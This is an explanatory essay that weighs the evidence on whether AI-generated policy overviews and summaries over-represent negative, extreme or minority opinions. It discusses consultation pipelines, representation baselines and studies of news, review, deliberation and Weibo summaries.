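# Do AI-generated policy overviews over-represent negative or extreme opinions?

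## How an AI policy overview is made and what over-representation means

An AI policy overview is a short text in which a language model summarizes what stakeholders think of a policy, based on many sources. These may be responses to a government consultation, speeches in a parliament, newspaper articles or posts on social media. A ministry might use an overview to learn what 4,000 citizens and companies think of a draft law, and someone who asks a search engine about the same law may see one above the links. An overview leaves out most of what people wrote, and it over-represents negative or extreme opinions if it gives them a larger share of the text than they have in the sources. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Some find that language models inflate such opinions, some find that models soften them, and others attribute the imbalance to party and language, or to who chose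 to respond.

Officials turn to these overviews because of the volume of text. The UK government runs around 500 public consultations a year, and analysing just one manually can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The page describes an AI tool due for wider release in 2027. Journalists have similar reasons. Press Gazette reported that about a quarter of the 1,004 UK journalists surveyed by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in late 2024 used AI for tasks such as story research and summarising. Among the public, 10 per cent of respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) got news from chatbots every week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and about a third of chatbot news users asked for summaries. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking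 through, 9 per cent used chatbots for news, but only 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often went on to the original source, so roughly half of the users mostly take the answer as it stands. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in consultation, argued in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* in August 2026 that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

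### From responses to overview

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, explain that further training then prepares it for tasks such as summarising. This training does not guarantee that the model will count responses, so it may summarise a thousand of them in a paragraph without counting them, unless someone built counting into the system around it.

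That system usually has several steps. A well-documented example is the pipeline that Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Traceable by Design*. They built it to analyse responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. The call drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025, on matters such as addictive design and exploitative subscriptions. About 94 per cent were short texts typed into a web form. The rest came with PDF attachments, mostly position papers and structured responses from institutions.

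In the selection stage, the system retrieves, samples or filters the sources that the model will read. Bertaglia and colleagues dropped three empty or unavailable entries and manually set aside attachments that were not themselves submissions, such as academic papers. Software then removed PDF pages that had fewer than 30 words or were so repetitive that they were probably scanning errors. It scored each remaining PDF paragraph on its length and its proportions of letters and digits, and withheld most low-scoring paragraphs from the model, though it kept a record of them. It did not score web-form texts. These rules don't concern opinion, but they could still shift the balance of opinion if people who attach long, figure-heavy documents think differently from people who type a few lines into a form, which is quite likely in a consultation on consumer law.

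A search engine or chatbot uses retrieval instead of working from a fixed set of responses. Software searches a large collection, ranks passages by how well they match the user's question, and passes only the best matches to the model. An article that ranks too low cannot appear in the overview. Sampling, which predates AI, has the same effect. Human analysts of large consultations sometimes work from only a sample, according to the UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

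Many systems next group the material into themes. Social researchers call the manual version thematic coding. An analyst reads some of the responses, attaches a short label to each meaningful passage and merges similar labels into themes. The list of themes is called the codebook, and the analyst then marks which themes each remaining response mentions. The Department for Transport recommends drawing the codebook from 100 to 200 responses. A sample of that size can miss rare opinions. An objection that 1 per cent of respondents raise has a better than one-in-three chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.

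A language model can label every response instead, but people still shape the themes. Bertaglia and colleagues gave theirs, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, seven preset topics and allowed it to add new ones where none fitted. About 11 per cent of the extracted items fell outside the preset list, under 1,458 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. The new topics included age verification and censorship by payment processors, which a fixed list would have missed. How themes are merged matters just as much. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge ran 63 United Nations documents through four methods of analysis. A script that sent each document separately to a GPT model produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using their own criteria. "Whoever writes those criteria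 decides which themes exist", they concluded. Criteria that put "scrap it" and "delay it" together under "concerns" make strong and mild critics indistinguishable, while criteria that split the opposition into five themes may give it five sentences in the overview.

At the writing stage, the model turns the selected sources into text. Bertaglia and colleagues' dashboard skips this stage and shows verbatim quotations instead of paraphrasing, with a link from each quotation to its source paragraph. By contrast, the experiments in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models write policy summaries directly from raw opinions.

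Finally, a person may review the result. In the Department for Transport's procedure, reviewers read a random sample of responses beside the list of themes before any report exists. This takes one to five hours per hundred responses. Reviewers can reword, merge or add themes. They can also remove themes they consider unimportant for policy, so review can introduce a tilt as well as catch one.

### Negative, extreme and minority opinions

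Suppose a city proposes to charge cars for entering its centre. A negative opinion is any opinion against the proposal, however mild. A shopkeeper who wants better buses before any charge has a negative but moderate opinion, and half the town may agree. An extreme opinion lies near either end of the scale from strongly against to strongly for, so a cyclist who wants the charge doubled and introduced immediately has an extreme opinion in favour. A minority opinion is one that few of the sources hold, and it may be mild. For example, three night-shift nurses who support the charge but ask the city to lift it at nine in the evening hold a minority opinion.

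An opinion can be negative, extreme and a minority view at once, as when 3 per cent of respondents want the charge scrapped and the council sacked. If 60 per cent wanted the same, the opinion would be just as extreme but would no longer be a minority view.

Here, a negative response is one that opposes the policy, whatever its tone. A resident may write furiously about exhaust fumes and support the charge, but software that scores only emotional tone would count that response as opposition. The first step in *ThemeFinder*, an open software package from the UK government, covers both tone and position. Sorting responses by position also has problems, because it puts an environmental group that rejects the charge as too low on the same side as a motorist who rejects any charge.

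Polarisation bias occurs when overviews systematically over-represent opinions at both ends of the scale and under-represent those in the middle. It can make a public with mostly mild opinions look bitterly divided, even if the balance between supporters and opponents is preserved.

### Baselines and standards

An opinion is over-represented if it takes up a larger share of the overview than of some baseline. The obvious baseline is the share of source texts that express the opinion. This is the fairest test of the software because the overview summarizes those texts, and anyone who has them can repeat the count.

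Counting respondents can give a different answer from counting documents, because one campaigner may send the same letter forty times and one trade association may write on behalf of thousands of members. The reason to prefer counting respondents is that a public authority owes participants a hearing, however many documents they send. One of the Gunning principles, the UK's legal test for fair consultation, is that authorities must consider responses conscientiously. The Consultation Institute argues that meeting this principle depends on whose views the authority considered, not on a large number on a spreadsheet.

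The widest baseline is the whole population. A policy binds people who never heard of the consultation, and readers easily take "respondents opposed" to mean "the public opposed". But people choose whether to respond, so an overview can match the responses perfectly and still misstate public opinion. For that reason, the Department for Transport warns against reading the prevalence of a theme as the proportion of the public who hold that view, and its guidance prefers wording such as "a dominant view was" to an exact percentage. Measuring public opinion requires a separate, representative survey. Medaglia (2025) uses the population baseline in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* when warning that AI tools may give too much weight to digitally savvy groups.

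Once a baseline is chosen, a standard is still needed for how much room each opinion should get. The proportional standard gives each opinion room in proportion to its share of the baseline, while the equal standard gives each distinct side the same room whatever its share. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, described both standards for summaries of tweets by different social groups. They declined to rank them because different applications may need different kinds of fairness. They justified the proportional standard by arguing that an author's group should not affect a text's chance of selection. Unlike the equal standard, the proportional standard also lets an official read the overview as a rough tally of opinions.

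The argument for equal room is that contributions should get attention on their merits. If two groups disagree and write texts of comparable quality, they have an equal claim to a reader's attention, even if one has more supporters, because the number of supporters doesn't make an argument better. Equal room may better serve a citizen who wants to understand a dispute before voting on it.

Real summaries can meet the standard of proportional representation and fail that of equal representation. Dash and colleagues had eight algorithms, all older than today's language models, each pick 50 tweets from 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election. The full set was 62 per cent pro-Republican, 31 per cent pro-Democratic and 7 per cent neutral. The ClusterRank algorithm picked 32, 15 and 3 tweets respectively, which is almost exactly proportional but far from equal. LSA picked 24, 20 and 6, which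 brought the two parties much closer to parity but left pro-Republican tweets well short of their share.

Designers can also choose neither. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a training prompt that instructs the model to label each opinion as agreement, disagreement or unclear, count the labels, and write a consensus view that respects the majority's decision. Under that rule, 51 per cent agreement and 95 per cent agreement lead to the same declared outcome.

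A proportional overview can leave out a rare objection that matters a great deal. In an overview of ten sentences, an opinion held by 1 per cent of respondents would get a tenth of a sentence, so in practice it would be omitted. If those respondents are dialysis patients who would pay the city's charge three times a week to reach hospital, omitting their objection defeats the purpose of the consultation. Lazar and Manuali fear losing both the views of the few people whom a policy would seriously harm and the one or two brilliant ideas in a consultation. In tweets about the allergy drug Claritin that Dash and colleagues used, women mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations and men did not, so a summary that under-represented the women's tweets could omit the warning.

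US law leaves room for this view. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the statute on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. The statute puts more weight on the substance of unique arguments, which few comments in a very large docket may contain. The UK Department for Transport has its tool extract "golden insights", rare themes with high policy relevance, and in its pilots these outnumbered the main themes by 749 to 480. An overview with one sentence per theme would have spent most of its sentences on the rare ones.

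If an overview gives the dialysis patients extra room, such as one sentence out of ten, a reader may assume that they make up a tenth of the respondents unless the sentence gives their number. The exception also depends on how serious the consequences are, which can't be judged by how strongly a response is worded. "Please exempt us" is a mild opinion with a serious reason behind it, and a furious rejection may only repeat information found in fifty other responses.

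### A worked example

Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 responses, one from each respondent, so counting sources or respondents gives the same baseline. Its overview has ten sentences that report opinions. An opinion's representation ratio is its share of the overview divided by its share of the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means the opinion is over-represented.

| Opinion | Responses | Share of responses | Sentences | Share of overview | Representation ratio |
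|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 100 | 10% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Mildly against | 150 | 15% | 1 | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 250 | 25% | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Mildly for | 300 | 30% | 2 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Strongly for | 200 | 20% | 3 | 30% | 1.5 |

Strong opponents' share of the overview is three times their share of the responses, while the share for people with mixed views falls by more than half. Negative opinion as a whole rises from 25 per cent of the responses to 40 per cent of the overview, a ratio of 1.6. Extreme opinion, the top and bottom rows together, doubles from 30 to 60 per cent. Supporters make up half of both the responses and the overview, so the 15 points that opponents gain all come from the mixed group.

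The total for negative opinion hides a split. Mild critics are under-represented, and the whole excess belongs to the strong ones. A researcher who sorted opinions only into for, mixed and against would report a negative tilt. Another who looked only at strength would report polarisation. Both would be right about the same ten sentences. (A single distance between the two distributions would register the departure without its direction.)

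With only ten sentences in the overview, the ratios are coarse. Mild critics' proportional share is 1.5 sentences, so rounding to one or two gives a ratio of 0.67 or 1.33, and neither means much. Rounding cannot explain the strong opponents' ratio of 3.0, because their proportional share was exactly one sentence and they got three. But one overview does not establish polarisation bias; the same pattern would have to recur across many.

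Dash and colleagues also describe a tolerance that US employment regulators use, under which a group faces adverse impact if its selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. Here strong opponents get three sentences per hundred responses, so every other group would need at least 2.4 to pass. Strong supporters get 1.5 and fail despite a representation ratio above 1, because the test compares them with the most favoured group, not with their own share.

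The ratio also does not show which stage caused the over-representation. Suppose the model read only 200 of the responses, and 50 of these came from strong opponents. The selection stage then raised their share from 10 to 25 per cent, a factor of 2.5, and the writing stage raised it from 25 to 30 per cent, a factor of 1.2. Multiplying these factors gives the ratio of 3.0. A better writing prompt would correct little of that, because most of the increase came from selection. The ratio depends on the choice of baseline too. If a poll found that only 5 per cent of the city's population were strongly opposed, the same three sentences would give a ratio of 6.

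The equal standard ignores the number of responses, so the result depends on what counts as a side. If each of the five positions is a side, each should get two sentences. Negative opinion should then get four sentences and has four, so it is no longer over-represented. The two extremes should also get four but have six, so they are still over-represented, though by less than before. If the sides are against, mixed and for, each should get three and a third sentences. Opponents have four and supporters have five, which makes supporters the most over-represented group. If the designer recognises only for and against, opponents have four sentences to supporters' five and could fairly ask for more. People with mixed views get less than their share on every count that includes them.

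## The case that summarisers inflate negative and extreme opinions

In the worked example, people with mixed views lost more than half of their share while both extremes gained. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, April 2026) found a similar pattern in real news summaries and called it polarisation bias. The paper is the main evidence for the view that language models inflate negative and extreme opinions. On this view, the model introduces the distortion when it writes the summary. Even with perfectly balanced sources, it would make people look more divided or more hostile than they are, so collecting a better sample of responses would not help.

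### The missing centre in FairNews

Huang and colleagues built a dataset called FairNews from an archive of American journalism. It contains 742 articles about 181 events, usually three or four per event. The researchers labelled each article left, centre or right using AllSides' ratings of news publishers' political leaning, and every event has at least one article with each label. They gave each event's articles to a model and asked for "a comprehensive summary that combines information from the following documents". They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

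For the balanced-input test, they used equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order. A classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, then estimated how much of each summary leaned each way. A summary that kept the balance would score about 0.33 on all three. The centre got between 0.041 and 0.223, and in nine of the 13 models it got less than 0.1. These three models include the lowest and the highest centre share:

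| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Representation ratio of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.67 |

This result's main strength is its consistency. All 13 models under-represented the centre, even though three companies trained them separately. Larger models did not reliably do better: Llama-3 70B gave the centre 0.053, while Llama-3 1B gave it 0.199. Changing the order of the articles made no significant difference to any of the study's fairness scores. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is something the models share, such as similar training text or the task of summarising itself.

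However, right-leaning content exceeded one third in all 13 models, while left-leaning content did so in only eight. In the other five, including Gemma-3 27B, the shares of left-leaning and centrist content both fell. Those five models tilted to the right, which the term "polarisation bias" describes poorly.

### Doubts about the measurement

Huang and colleagues took the balance of the source articles from the publishers' labels but the balance of the summaries from the classifier, and they do not report how the classifier would have labelled the source articles. If it would have labelled only 8 per cent of them as centre, a summary with a centre share of 0.08 would have kept the balance exactly, and the missing centre would be an artefact of the difference in method. Running the classifier on the 742 articles would be an easy way to check this.

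There are good reasons to distrust this classifier, bucketresearch's *politicalBiasBERT*. It is a version of BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested it on samples from 12 datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false labels. The classifier scored 57 on the dataset used to train it, 37 and 46 on two other collections of news, and 22 on a set of very short statements. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33.

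The training data came from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), whose experiments suggest why such a classifier might fail on machine-written text. The paper's BERT model labelled 80 per cent of articles correctly when it had seen other articles from the same outlets in training, but only 37 per cent when the outlets were unfamiliar, which is worse than always choosing the most common label (42 per cent). It had largely learned to recognise house styles. When used to identify the outlet instead, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80 per cent of articles. A summary written by Llama has no newspaper's house style, so it too is unfamiliar to the classifier.

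Random errors alone would not make the centre disappear, because they would fall on all three labels. The classifier would have to underuse the "centre" label, which it may do. Volf and Simko found that classifiers overuse "left" and "right" unless the three labels are almost equally common in training. In the data from Baly and colleagues, 37 per cent of articles are labelled right, 35 per cent left and 28 per cent centre. The FairNews summaries, averaged over the 13 models, have the same order, with right first and centre last. The imbalance in the training data is mild, so this is only weak evidence that the classifier underuses "centre".

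The classifier probably does not explain everything, because the models summarised the same articles and their centre shares still differed fivefold. Something in the writing must have caused that difference, but not necessarily the treatment of opinions. The classifier may be responding to length or style. Gemma-3 1B, which had the second-highest centre share, wrote the shortest summaries in the study, and Qwen2.5 72B, which had the highest, wrote shorter ones than the smaller Qwen models.

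The publishers' labels are a smaller problem, and errors in them could make the case stronger. Baly and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of articles had a different label from their outlet. But *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that human annotators found many centrist articles at every publisher they examined, including those with a clear leaning. If some of the "left" and "right" articles in FairNews were really centrist, the centre made up more than one third of the sources, and the summaries under-represented it by more than the table suggests.

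Even with a flawless classifier, this result would not establish the claim about extreme opinions. A right-leaning newspaper can publish a mild opinion, and a centrist one can quote a furious opponent. FairNews also merges AllSides' "lean left" with "left" and "lean right" with "right", so it cannot separate moderate from strong partisanship. For example, an article supporting a city's road charge with generous exemptions and one calling for a total ban on cars might both come from left-leaning outlets. The test could not distinguish a summary that included only the first article's view from one that included only the second's.

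Studies that apply the same measure to both articles and summaries find less inflation. Huang and colleagues measured emotional tone this way and found the summaries only slightly less neutral than their sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets and 41,331 summaries by three web browsers. Summaries were neutral for 94.7 per cent of the articles rated ideologically neutral. In tone, they were more neutral than the source for 35 per cent of negative articles and more negative for 9 per cent of neutral ones. These results make it unlikely that summarisers generally under-represent the centre. But each browser summary covered a single article, so the software never had to divide a short text among competing sources, as it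 must in FairNews and in any consultation.

### Amazon's review summaries

Complaints that AI summaries inflate criticism are older than FairNews. Amazon began using AI to write short summaries of customer reviews in August 2023, and by December sellers were objecting to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon's AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023). Bloomberg looked at dozens of the summaries and compared several with the original reviews. The full report is in The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*.

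The board game Brass Birmingham had an average of 4.7 stars from more than 500 shoppers. The last of the three sentences in its summary mentioned "mixed opinions on ease of use". Bloomberg found only four reviews that one could read as critical of this, fewer than 1 per cent of the ratings, yet the criticism took up about a third of the text. That is a representation ratio above 30. Other products had similar problems, but one had the opposite:

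| Product | Ratings | Customers with the complaint | Share of ratings | Complaint in the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game (ease of use) | over 500 | 4 | under 1% | Yes |
| Tennis balls (smell) | over 4,300 | 7 | about 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars (rusting lids) | over 3,000 | 16 | about 0.5% | Yes |
| Backpack (cheap straps) | 21,315 | over 900 | about 4% | No |

The system overlooked 900 complaints about the backpack's straps but reported seven about smelly tennis balls, which would be unlikely if it always exaggerated criticism. The examples suggest that it paid little attention to how common a complaint was, which can inflate criticism or hide it. Bloomberg gave no count of how many summaries overstated criticism and how many understated it, and the examples can't be used to estimate this because reporters picked them for a story about exaggeration.

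The baseline matters here too. Shoppers can leave a star rating without writing anything, and most people who write about a board game may never mention how easy it is to use. If only ten did and four were critical, "mixed opinions" would fairly describe those ten, but a shopper would probably assume it described buyers in general. For the tennis balls, shoppers could find out how few people had complained, but only by clicking a button marked "smell".

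Amazon replied that the summaries helped customers find products and increased sellers' sales. It said it had heard very few concerns and would keep improving the feature. Bloomberg's examples come from the first few months of a product that Amazon intended to change, but they are useful as an early, countable illustration of a rare complaint taking up a large part of a summary.

### Experiments with chains of retelling

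Other researchers have tested what models keep and drop with a version of the children's game of telephone. One copy of a model writes a new version of a text, the next copy sees only that version, and so on. Preferences too small to notice in one summary can add up along the chain. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), a study of this method, cites experiments by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) that found human-like biases in such chains, including biases concerning positivity and threat-related information. People tend to pass on bad news and threats more readily than good news. A model with the same bias would keep a warning that a road charge will close local shops and drop a remark that the air will be a little cleaner.

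Later experiments, however, found that negative emotion faded in AI retellings, particularly when it had a moral charge. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 retellings with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. They also wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that contained the same facts but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the gap between these texts shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. The most assertive texts lost 2.3 points on average and the most tentative gained 1.7, so expressed certainty moved towards the middle, which is the reverse of polarisation bias.

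The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A bias towards threats affects which content survives, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's scores measure how emotional and certain the surviving text sounds. A warning that shops will close can outlast everything else in a text and still be phrased calmly. The increase in assertiveness among tentative texts also gives some support to the view that summarisers inflate opinions, because an objection becomes stronger when it loses its hesitation.

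Their chains also dropped whole viewpoints. A balanced text presented three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one was still recognisable after 100 retellings. When competing political arguments appeared together, strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones tended to disappear. This would favour extreme opinions only if their holders argue better than moderates do, which nobody has shown. A real overview also involves far fewer than 100 retellings, although most of the losses came within the first 20.

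### How inflation could arise

The loss of numbers is the best-documented of the possible mechanisms. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts was an invented news report on a city's plan to renovate three libraries, including a survey in which 62 per cent of residents supported the plan, 27 per cent opposed it and 11 per cent were undecided. The city's name survived in every chain, but percentages had a half-life of one to three retellings. That is short enough to matter in practice, because a consultation system may use a separate model call for each step.

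Once the numbers are gone, the writing model has a list of themes but no information about how common each one is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents support the road charge and give the same two reasons, cleaner air and less traffic. The other 100 oppose it and raise eight different problems, from deliveries to hospital visits. An overview with one sentence per theme gives 80 per cent of its sentences to the opinions of 10 per cent of respondents, a representation ratio of 8, even if it doesn't exaggerate any single objection. This result depends on critics having more varied reasons than supporters, which is plausible when a proposal can go wrong in many ways. If supporters had the more varied reasons, the same system would inflate support.

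A common sentence pattern can have a similar effect. The summaries of the board game and the mason jars both contained a sentence beginning with "However, some". This pattern gives dissent a whole sentence however few people dissent, which is a third of the text in a three-sentence summary, and "some" can mean four people or 400. The related pattern "some say, others say" follows the equal standard, but it has room for only two positions, so it leaves out people in the middle, such as a shopkeeper who would accept the charge once the buses improve. It is unclear how often models use these patterns. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, impersonal lists of "pillars" or "dimensions" tended to replace phrases like "some argue", so the pattern may depend on what designers ask for.

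Extreme or negative opinions might also be easier to extract because they are vivid. "Rusting lids" takes two words, while "I'd support the charge if carers were exempt and the buses came first" takes far more. A model that shortens the second may keep the support and drop the conditions, which turns a mild opinion into a firm one. In the library experiment, hedged wording was among the first things to disappear, with half of it gone after a single retelling. If the missing centre in FairNews is real, this is a natural explanation, since centrist texts often consist of qualifications.

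Xia and colleagues found, however, that browser summaries toned down anger in 56 per cent of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into only 2 per cent of those that did not. Concrete details seem to survive better than strong feelings. Sums of money and quantities were well preserved in the library experiment. An overview with both tendencies would contain many specific complaints in polite language.

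A model may also strengthen an opinion when it rewords it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a summary of articles about Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in US politics. In the source articles, 95 per cent of the mentions of Mueller were neutral, but in the summary two thirds were negative. The summary called the investigation "controversial" and Mueller's tactics "aggressive". The researchers chose this case to demonstrate their measurements, so it doesn't show how often such shifts happen.

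Larger studies of rewording concern posts that people write with a model's help, rather than overviews. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and found that the models generally shifted the opinion anyway. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, which makes supporters sound keener and opponents sound milder. On most topics, an overview with the same bias would exaggerate extreme support and understate extreme opposition.

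Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, a shift about large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 per cent of their own side. Comments that were probably written with a model's help, judging by signs such as length and predictable wording, tended to echo and reinforce the post they answered. Over the same period, toxicity and hostility declined.

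The comparison between replying and summarising is weaker because a reply has one post to agree with, while an overview covers hundreds of people who disagree with each other. An overview therefore has no single opinion to echo unless the official's question suggests one. The distinction between opinion and tone is more likely to apply to overviews. An overview could sound calmer than the responses and still make respondents seem more firmly for or against the policy than they were, and a test that measured only anger or negativity would not detect this.

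## The case that summarisers favour the majority and soften criticism

Several studies suggest that AI overviews are more likely to understate respondents' hostility than to exaggerate it. On this view, a language model that has to compress 1,000 responses keeps what many people wrote, drops what only a few wrote, and phrases the remaining criticism politely. A ministry could then press ahead with a policy that many people dislike, whereas an overview that exaggerated hostility may lead it to drop a policy that most people accept.

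Summarisers may give majority opinions too much space, and they may also soften the tone of criticism. Either could be true without the other. For example, an overview might mention every objection to a city's road charge but make them all sound like minor reservations. The main evidence about space comes from an experiment with opinions on public questions, while the evidence about tone comes mostly from social media, news and product reviews.

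### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, first posted in October 2025, describes DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions for testing how well models summarise public deliberation. It contains 3,000 opinions written by people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, with different people answering each question. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Eighteen models summarised the opinions.

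The researchers measured how closely each summary reflected each person's view, which they called representativeness. They had 4,500 other people write their own opinion on one of the questions and rate a summary from 1 to 5. They then trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score each summary against each source opinion from 0 to 1. The model's scores agree only moderately with human ratings.

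To test how minority opinions fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact on the US economy and society, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Respondents counted as the minority if they said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. With every model, their opinions scored lower on representativeness than everyone else's, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on AI.

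A second definition of a minority used only the texts. Software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. An opinion counted as an outlier if the space around its embedding was much emptier than the space around its 20 nearest neighbours. Outliers scored an average of 0.03 lower than other opinions on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers repeated this test on the original ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models.

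Minority groups are small, so their scores could differ from the rest by chance. To rule this out, the researchers drew random groups of the same size, whose scores differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002.

The two definitions pick out almost entirely different people, with fewer than 10 per cent of those who met at least one meeting both. On tariffs, the reported figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 respondents met both, compared with about 12 if the definitions were unrelated. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, but many others had written the same. An outlier who argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race did not feel unusual, and neither did one who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

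### How much the gaps matter

A gap of 0.08 out of 1 is about two thirds of a point on the original five-point rating, and the average outlier gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points. These conversions are needed because the researchers combined the ratings with comparisons between summaries, which gave a scale eight points wide, and then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality, so for someone in the tariff minority, the disadvantage could be about as large as getting a summary from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of GPT-5 Mini. The other gaps are half that size or less, but they are still good evidence of a real tendency, because all 18 models, from six developers, had it.

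It is less clear that this tendency is a fault. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents complain that tariffs raise prices and one writes about race. An overview that perfectly followed the proportional standard would discuss prices at length and hardly mention race. The 90 would find more of their view in it than the one would, so it too would have a representativeness gap. The researchers did not report the representation ratios needed to show that minority opinions got less than their share. Whatever the ratios, the gap is a fault under the equal standard, or for anyone who wants overviews to keep rare but serious objections.

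The results also provide little evidence about negative or extreme opinions. On tariffs, the software looked for outliers separately among people who expected a positive, a negative or a neutral effect. An outlier was therefore someone with an unusual reason for their position, even if the position itself was very common. A summary could give opponents of tariffs twice their share of the text and still leave out most of their unusual reasons.

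According to the researchers, the people who felt in the minority often expressed themselves with less confidence, in phrases such as "I'm not sure", so they are not a good stand-in for extremists either. If summaries neglect hesitant people, that is at least as consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that centrist content disappears from news summaries as it is with a bias towards the majority.

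### Positive summaries on Weibo

Evidence about tone comes from Weibo, one of China's largest social media platforms, which began adding AI summaries to trending hashtags in 2024. For each hashtag, Weibo's system selects some of the posts and writes a summary from them. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, published in Computational Communication Research in 2026, could measure selection and writing separately because Weibo shows which posts it used. The study covered 2,421 summaries from November 2024, the 22,172 posts behind them, and 644,485 posts that used the same hashtags. A sentiment classifier scored every text on a scale that usually runs from -2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

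| Texts | Mean sentiment | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | |
| Posts selected for the summary | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

Both stages made the result more positive, but the writing stage accounted for about nine tenths of the total shift. If the measurements are right, a perfectly representative sample of posts would have removed only a small part of it.

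The evidence for the selection stage is weaker than the study's main test suggests. Weibo's system used only about nine posts per hashtag, out of an average of 266. For each hashtag, the researchers tested whether the scores of all posts differed from the typical score of the selected posts, and found a significant difference for 1,939 hashtags, or 80 per cent. But the test doesn't account for how much the typical score of nine posts varies by chance. If scores followed a bell curve and every hashtag had the average number of posts, random selection would produce a significant difference for roughly three quarters of hashtags. The averages in the table are better evidence, since random differences largely cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. They point to a real but small preference for positive posts. The researchers noticed that the system tended to choose posts by influential users, such as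 verified institutions and accounts with many followers, which could explain this preference.

The much larger shift at the writing stage may come partly from comparing short posts with a long summary. If five of nine posts about a new tax are happy (scoring 1.5 each) and four are unhappy (-1 each), their average score is about 0.4. The summary gets a single score, and if it opens with the majority view, the classifier may give it a 1 even if it also describes the complaints. A fairer comparison would join the nine posts into one text and score that.

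The study also suggests that the summariser adopts the dominant mood of a discussion and strengthens it, at least when that mood is positive. Judging by the sample sizes in its second experiment, 1,567 summaries were positive and 642 (29 per cent) were negative. For the overall mean to reach 1.04, the positive summaries must have averaged about 1.5, which is close to the top of the scale. Posts under hashtags with negative summaries were also much more negative than other posts. This supports the claim that summarisers favour the majority, but it doesn't fit a system that only softens, which would have moved scores towards zero.

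Weibo's political setting also limits how far the study's findings apply to a ministry elsewhere. The Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online, and the researchers argue that this pressure shapes the training data, design and use of Weibo's AI. Another platform using the same kind of model might not have the same positive tilt. Many trending hashtags also concern entertainment or lifestyle, and a cheerful text about a singer's new album doesn't express support for a policy.

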